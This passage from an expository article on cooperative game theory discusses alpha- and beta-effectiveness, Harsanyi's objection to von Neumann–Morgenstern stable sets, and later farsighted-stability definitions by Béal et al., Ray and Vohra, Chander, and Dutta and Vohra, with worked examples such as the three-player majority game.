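| | Player 3 chooses left | Player 3 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Plan B | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

If player 3 chooses left with probability q, players 1 and 2 can follow plan A with probability 1 − q, and each then gets 0 on average. Player 3 therefore cannot keep them from getting 0 each, but they cannot guarantee that outcome in advance. If they might follow plan A, player 3 can choose left and player 2 loses, and if they might follow plan B, player 3 can choose right and player 1 loses. So they can object to a payoff vector that gives each of them −1/4 under beta-effectiveness but not under alpha-effectiveness.

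The difference disappears if players 1 and 2 can pay each other. Their payoffs add up to 0 in every cell, so they can secure a total of exactly 0 on either definition. The two definitions agree whenever payoff is transferable, because only the coalition's total then matters. S and the other players can therefore be treated as the two sides of a zero-sum game over that total. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the most that S can guarantee equals the most that the others cannot stop it from getting.

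Neither definition uses player 3's payoffs, and Aumann leaves them out of the example. Both definitions therefore allow the outsiders to harm S as much as they can, even when doing so severely harms them too, which can make v(S) too low. Neither definition gives S any control over the outsiders' payoffs.

Aumann favours the beta version when the same players play the game repeatedly. He considers agreements that no coalition can leave in a way that raises every member's average payoff over many rounds. He shows that the payoffs from these agreements are exactly the core under beta-effectiveness. If a coalition breaks such an agreement, the outsiders can switch permanently to a plan that stops its members from all doing better, even if the coalition plays its best reply.

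A single number v(S) also cannot describe a coalition whose prospects depend on how the outsiders group themselves. Laplace Mermoud cites the economist Eric Maskin, who considers the formation of several coalitions at once perhaps the most important open problem in cooperative theory. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) studies players who care about how everyone is grouped. Under a condition called order-preserving preferences, each such problem corresponds to a simpler one in which the outsiders' grouping doesn't matter. Both problems have the same absorbing sets, which are the sets of partitions where a sequence of objections ends up.

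### Why the outsiders might agree

Laplace Mermoud defends domination by treating it as a threat. The members of S demand x and threaten to leave the grand coalition if they do not get it. The outsiders give in because x leaves them at least as much as they could make without S.

He proves this for balanced games. Suppose x dominates y via S, and take any timetable on which the outsiders could work among themselves, that is, any balanced collection of coalitions T on N∖S with weights λ_T. Then

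x(N∖S) = v(N) − x(S) ≥ v(N) − v(S) ≥ Σ λ_T v(T).

The first inequality holds because S can give its members their payoffs in x without help from outsiders. The second holds because adding S to the timetable with a weight of 1 gives a timetable for all the players, and in a balanced game no such timetable produces more than v(N). In the flow game, b and c together get 6 units in (2, 3, 3, 2), but they could carry only 4 without a and d.

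The theorem bounds the outsiders' total payoff but not how they divide it. In the five-player game where a coalition's worth is the number of the pairs {1,2} and {3,4} that it contains, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 1) dominates (0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2) via {1,2}. The three outsiders get 1 in total, which is what they could make by themselves. But player 5, who contributes nothing, gets all of it, and players 3 and 4 would do better to leave and share 1 between them. Laplace Mermoud accepts that a third coalition may reject the new vector, so he explains why the outsiders as a group might give way, but not how their individual payoffs are settled.

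Ray and Vohra reply that nobody needs to settle the outsiders' payoffs, which they regard as a convenience for comparing vectors of the same length. Whether x dominates y via a coalition S depends only on what the members of S can afford and whether they gain, so changing the outsiders' payoffs in x never affects it. They conclude that control over outsiders makes no difference to the core or to stable sets.

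Outsiders' payoffs do not matter for the core of a superadditive game, since any objection by S excludes y whatever the outsiders get. They do seem to matter for stable sets, because there the objection must itself belong to the set, and membership depends on everyone's payoff. In the majority game, for example, one stable set always gives player 3 a payoff of 0.2. Its member (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) dominates (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) via {1,2}. If players 1 and 2 could settle only their own payoffs, and player 3 got nothing when left alone, they could not reach any member of the set. The stable set of the three even splits does not have this problem, because the player left out of each pair gets 0 anyway.

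One can defend the set with the fixed 0.2 when the game is a vote, because two players with a majority can pass any division of the dollar, including one that leaves player 3 with 20 cents. The rules of the vote therefore give S control over an outsider's payoff. Two pipe owners who leave a network have no comparable control over the payoffs of the other owners.

### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi questioned the reason von Neumann and Morgenstern gave for ignoring some objections. His argument has four steps:

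1. Suppose x belongs to a stable set V, and a vector y outside V dominates x via S.
2. Some z in V dominates y, so y will not last.
3. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treat this as a reason for S to stay at x.
4. But S may foresee the move to z. If all its members get more in z than in x, they gain by moving to y, however briefly it lasts.

Internal stability does not prevent this, because it excludes z only if some coalition prefers z to x and can secure on its own what z gives its members. In *An Equilibrium-Point Interpretation of Stable Sets and a Proposed Alternative Definition* (1974), Harsanyi supported the objection with a model of bargaining in which the players' strategies determine which payoff vectors are stationary.

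His remedy was to let a domination take several steps. A vector x farsightedly dominates y if there is a chain of vectors z⁰, z¹, …, zᵐ, with z⁰ = y and zᵐ = x, and a coalition Sₖ for each step from zᵏ⁻¹ to zᵏ, such that

- Sₖ can afford its share of zᵏ, and
- every member of Sₖ gets more in x than in zᵏ⁻¹.

Under farsighted domination, a moving coalition compares its present payoffs with the final ones and disregards everything in between. Ordinary domination is the special case in which the chain of moves has one step. A farsighted stable set meets the same two stability conditions as an ordinary stable set, with farsighted domination replacing ordinary domination.

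Harsanyi also considered a stricter version, in which each coalition must gain from its own move as well as from the final result. Ray and Vohra note that with three players this version is equivalent to ordinary domination. Suppose {1,2} moves from y to z, {2,3} moves from z to x, and players 1 and 2 both prefer x to y. Player 3 gets more in x than in z, so players 1 and 2 together get less in x than in z. Since {1,2} can secure their total in z, it can also secure their smaller total in x, so x already dominates y via {1,2}. The same argument shortens longer chains.

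In the majority game, therefore, foresight changes something only if a coalition may make a move that brings it no immediate gain. Start from (1/2, 1/2, 0), one of the three even splits:

- Player 3 moves alone to (1, 0, 0). Player 3 still gets 0, which a single player can afford, and expects to end with 1/2.
- Players 2 and 3 move to (0, 1/2, 1/2). They can afford it, and each of them goes from 0 to 1/2.

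The split (0, 1/2, 1/2) farsightedly dominates (1/2, 1/2, 0). Both belong to the set of three even splits, so that set is not farsightedly stable under Harsanyi's definition.

The chain works only because player 3 took half a dollar from player 2 and gave it to player 1. Without that transfer, player 2 would still have 1/2 and no reason to join player 3. A player with one vote out of three cannot redistribute the dollar, either by voting or by walking away. The definition allows the move because affordability restricts only player 3's own payoff. Letting S set outsiders' payoffs did no harm when S needed only one step, but here it makes the next coalition possible.

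### What follows if coalitions can rearrange outsiders' payoffs

Béal, Durieu and Solal (2007), in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-Games*, worked out what Harsanyi's relation implies for every game with transferable payoff. If some coalition other than N is worth more than its members can get separately, every farsighted stable set contains a single imputation. In that case, an imputation x forms such a set exactly when some coalition S smaller than N is worth at least the total that x gives its members, and x gives each of them more than they can get alone. If no smaller coalition gains by cooperating, no imputation farsightedly dominates another, and the only farsighted stable set contains all imputations.

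In the majority game, every imputation that pays at least two players something is therefore a farsighted stable set by itself. Take (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and suppose the players start from the equal division. Béal and colleagues' proof gives a chain with three moves:

1. Player 1 moves to (0, 1, 0), giving the whole dollar to player 2.
2. Player 3 moves to (1, 0, 0), giving it to player 1.
3. Players 2 and 3, who now have nothing, move to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

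Everyone who moves prefers the final vector to what they had just before moving. But in the last step, players 2 and 3 control the whole dollar and settle for 20 cents of it between them. A similar chain leads to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) from any other starting point.

Béal and colleagues also discuss a bankruptcy in which four creditors claim 13, 9, 21 and 4 units from an estate of 7. A coalition's worth is whatever remains after the other creditors receive their claims in full, so creditors 1, 2 and 3 are worth 3 together, all four are worth 7, and every other coalition is worth nothing. Creditor 4 gets at most the full claim of 4 in the core but at least that much in a farsighted stable set, which leaves no more than 3 for the three larger creditors to share.

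From (2, 2, 2, 1), for example, creditor 4 moves to (0, 0, 7, 0). Creditors 1 and 2 respond by moving to (0, 0, 0, 7), and the three larger creditors then take the 3 units they can secure, which gives (1, 1, 1, 4). Béal and colleagues present the result as an effect of foresight. They add that a moving coalition has to specify the outsiders' payoffs to provoke or prevent later proposals, and that the chain of moves shows only what may happen. Foresight explains why creditor 4 would want to reassign the other creditors' 6 units, but not what would allow creditor 4 to do so.

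Harsanyi's relation also excludes much of the core. Every farsighted chain between imputations ends with a move by a coalition smaller than N, because no imputation gives every player more than another imputation does. The final payoffs to that coalition's members must sum to no more than its worth. In the interior of the core, every coalition smaller than N gets more than its worth, so no chain can end there. In the game where a pair is worth 10 and all three players together are worth 20, the equal division therefore cannot be farsightedly stable, but (14, 3, 3) can be, even though players 2 and 3 could get 5 each as a pair.

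Players who contribute nothing can also do well. In the five-player game, (0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6) is farsightedly stable by itself because players 1 and 2 can obtain their shares, even though it gives 0.6 to player 5, who adds nothing to any coalition. Ray and Vohra point out that such a player never receives anything in an ordinary stable set.

On the other hand, Harsanyi's relation makes it easy for a stable set to exist. Diamantoudi and Xue (2005), in *Lucas' Counter Example Revisited*, had already shown that Lucas's ten-player game has a farsighted stable set containing only the vector that pays each odd-numbered player 0.8 and each even-numbered player 0.2. Under Harsanyi's stricter relation, they found exactly one stable set for that game, which contains the whole core.

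Chwe proposed a more cautious alternative in 1994, the largest consistent set. It excludes a vector only if some coalition has a move that would benefit all its members whichever acceptable outcome followed. Béal and colleagues prove that this set excludes nothing in a game with at least four players where disjoint coalitions always gain by merging.

### Restricting what a moving coalition can change

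Ray and Vohra keep Harsanyi's chains but limit each move. They compare states, which record the coalitions that have formed as well as the payoffs. Each coalition can divide only what it produces. When a coalition T moves, it may stay together and divide its worth as it likes. Any existing coalition with no member in T stays together and keeps its payoffs.

T may also leave former partners behind. For some of their results, Ray and Vohra assume that these players' payoffs depend on what they had before and move in the same direction, so T cannot favour one of them over another.

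In the majority game, this blocks player 3's plan. If player 3 leaves the grand coalition at (1/2, 1/2, 0), players 1 and 2 still control the dollar and keep 1/2 each. No even split offers either of them more, so neither will join a further move. The set of three even splits is farsightedly stable again.

The new rules also restore the core vectors that Harsanyi's relation excludes. In the game where pairs are worth 10, suppose the players are at (14, 3, 3) and player 2 wants the equal division, which pays 6⅔ each. Player 2 leaves and temporarily gets nothing. Players 1 and 3 have 10 between them, so at least one of them gets less than 6⅔ and also leaves. All three are then on their own with nothing, so they all gain by re-forming the grand coalition at the equal division. The grand coalition could never make the last move when every move was between imputations, but it can here because the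 players first split up and were getting nothing.

Reaching (14, 3, 3) is harder. Player 1 cannot get 14 alone, and players 2 and 3 can form a pair and take 5 each. Once they do, neither will help bring about a vector that gives them 3.

Ray and Vohra generalise this with a condition called separability. An efficient payoff vector is separable if, whenever disjoint coalitions that together leave out at least one player can each obtain their share on their own, some coalition among the remaining players can too. They prove that a payoff vector forms a farsighted stable set by itself exactly when it is separable. Every vector in the interior of the core is separable, because no coalition smaller than the full set of players can obtain its share on its own. In a superadditive game, every separable vector is in the core.

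Lucas's game has separable vectors even though its core has no interior. One gives each odd-numbered player 0.9 and each even-numbered player 0.1. Diamantoudi and Xue's vector, which gives them 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, is not separable, because the five odd-numbered players can obtain their total of 4 on their own and the even-numbered players can obtain nothing without them.

Farsighted stable sets do not always contain core vectors, however. Suppose a coalition is worth 1 if it contains player 1 and at least one of players 2 and 3, and is worth nothing otherwise. The core contains only (1, 0, 0), which is not separable because players 2 and 3 can get 0 without player 1, but player 1 cannot get 1 alone. Each farsighted stable set of this game gives player 1 a fixed amount strictly between 0 and 1 and includes every division of the rest between players 2 and 3. None of these sets contains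 the core vector, which belongs to every ordinary stable set. If the grand coalition is worth even slightly more than 1, the core has an interior, and Ray and Vohra show that the only farsighted stable sets are then those consisting of a single separable vector.

Ray and Vohra left open whether every game with transferable payoff has a farsighted stable set under these rules. In their 2015 article, they studied simple games, where every coalition either wins or loses. Their results suggest that no game has both a farsighted stable set with one payoff vector and one with several.

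Matching markets without transfers are a useful comparison because partners have no payoff to redistribute among outsiders. Mauleon, Vannetelbosch and Vergote, in *von Neumann-Morgenstern farsightedly stable sets in two-sided matching*, show that in one-to-one matching the farsighted stable sets are exactly the sets consisting of a single core matching. Ordinary stable sets, by contrast, can include matchings outside the core, such as the exchange of jobs described earlier.

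### Restricting which objections count

Chander (2015), in *An Infinitely Farsighted Stable Set*, keeps ordinary domination but limits the vectors with which a coalition may object. His example has two polluting firms, 1 and 2, and a laundry, firm 3, which suffers from their smoke. Separately, the three firms can earn $3,000, $8,000 and $24,000. Firms 1 and 2 can earn $15,000 together, firms 1 and 3 can earn $31,000, firms 2 and 3 can earn $36,000, and all three can earn $40,000. Giving every pair at least what it can earn together would take $41,000, so the core is empty.

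Suppose the firms have agreed on (5,250, 9,750, 25,000). Firms 2 and 3 could leave and take 10,000 and 26,000. Firm 1 would then earn 3,000 on its own, but it could attract firm 2 with an offer of 11,000 and keep 4,000. That would leave firm 3, the laundry, alone with 24,000, less than the 25,000 it had at the start. A farsighted laundry might therefore refuse to leave with firm 2. Foresight has the opposite effect in Harsanyi's argument, where it encourages a coalition to object.

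Chander admits an imputation as a deviation only if it is feasible for the objecting coalition and gives some coalition smaller than N exactly its worth. A deviation is credible if it belongs to a set of deviations that is stable under ordinary domination among deviations. His solution consists of every imputation that no member of this stable set dominates. It always contains the core, and Chander proves that it exists for superadditive games with three players and for convex games of any size.

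In the majority game, the deviations are the imputations that give at least one player nothing. The three even splits form a stable set of deviations and dominate every other imputation, so they are also a solution in Chander's sense. The set of all imputations that give player 3 a fixed positive amount c, less than 1/2, is not a solution in this sense, because only two of its members give some player nothing and neither dominates (1/2, 0, 1/2).

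Chander considers this definition safe from Harsanyi's criticism because it makes foresight part of a deviation's credibility. But his solution still tests single steps. It rules out objections that will not last, whereas Harsanyi argued that a coalition might choose such an objection to provoke the next one.

### Whether each coalition makes its best move

Both Harsanyi's relation and Ray and Vohra's version require a moving coalition to end up better off than it is now. Neither requires it to choose its best move. Vohra and Ray (2018), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, illustrate the problem with two players and four states:

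| State | Payoffs of players 1 and 2 | Possible move |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | player 1 can move to b |
| b | 0, 0 | player 2 can move to c or d |
| c | 10, 10 | none |
| d | 0, 20 | none |

State c farsightedly dominates a, because player 1 can move to b and player 2 can then move to c, which both prefer. The only farsighted stable set is therefore {c, d}. But player 2 would do better to move from b to d than to c. If player 1 expects that, player 1 stays at a, even though a is not in the farsighted stable set.

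Dutta and Vohra (2015), in *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability*, require moves to be optimal. All players share the same expectations about what will follow each state, and a coalition may move only if it has no better move given those expectations. The expectations depend on the current state and not on how the players reached it. Dutta and Vartiainen (2020) allow expectations to depend on the history of moves, and they prove that a solution then exists for every finite game. A solution also exists for games with transferable payoff in which a coalition's worth may depend on how the other players are grouped, a class that includes games with ordinary characteristic functions.

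History matters because players can treat a state differently if someone deviated to reach it. In the game where player 1 is indispensable, the farsighted stable sets fix player 1's payoff. Vohra and Ray show that no expectations based on the current state alone can support these sets. Dutta and Vohra's solution for the same game can consist of (0.75, 0.25, 0), (0.75, 0, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), where player 1's payoff varies.

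Vohra and Ray then test farsighted stable sets against a very strict requirement called absolute maximality. It requires that, after any history of moves, no coalition can do better by intervening, even when it is another coalition's turn to move. They give two properties that together guarantee this. The first is close to internal stability, and every farsighted stable set of a simple game has it. The second ensures that the players can deny someone the benefit of an unwelcome move without hurting anyone else. It requires that whenever player j gets more in one member b of the set than in another member a, some member gives j no more than a does and gives everyone else at least as much as b does.

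A set with a single payoff vector automatically passes the strictest of these tests. The three even splits, which form the best-known stable set of the majority game, also pass, provided that nobody can rearrange the payoffs of players who have not moved. For example, player 2 prefers (1/2, 1/2, 0) to (1/2, 0, 1/2), but the second split keeps player 2 at 0 and gives players 1 and 3 at least as much as the first.

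Other farsighted stable sets fail. In one of Vohra and Ray's examples, four players divide a dollar, and the smallest winning coalitions are {1,2,3}, {1,4}, {2,4} and {3,4}. The stable set pays 1/3 each to players 1, 2 and 3 if they win together, and otherwise 2/3 to player 4 and 1/3 to player 4's partner. From (0, 0, 0.36, 0.64), player 4 would return to the set by joining player 1 or 2, leaving player 3 with nothing. Player 3 can prevent this by walking out first. If the remaining three share the 0.36 equally, the payoffs become (0.12, 0.12, 0, 0.76), and player 4 now has more than the 2/3 that either alliance would pay. Players 1, 2 and 3 then form a coalition, which gives player 3 1/3.

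No single farsighted relation has replaced the one from 1944. The two 2026 papers already discussed, on labour markets and on one-to-one matching, still define their stable sets using one-step objections. *Characterizing Von Neumann-Morgenstern Stable Sets in Infinite Sets* (2026) allows many kinds of relation, but its result about undominated elements is of little use for Harsanyi's relation. Béal and colleagues show that if any coalition smaller than N gains by cooperating, every imputation is farsightedly dominated by another, which leaves no undominated imputations from which to build a stable set.
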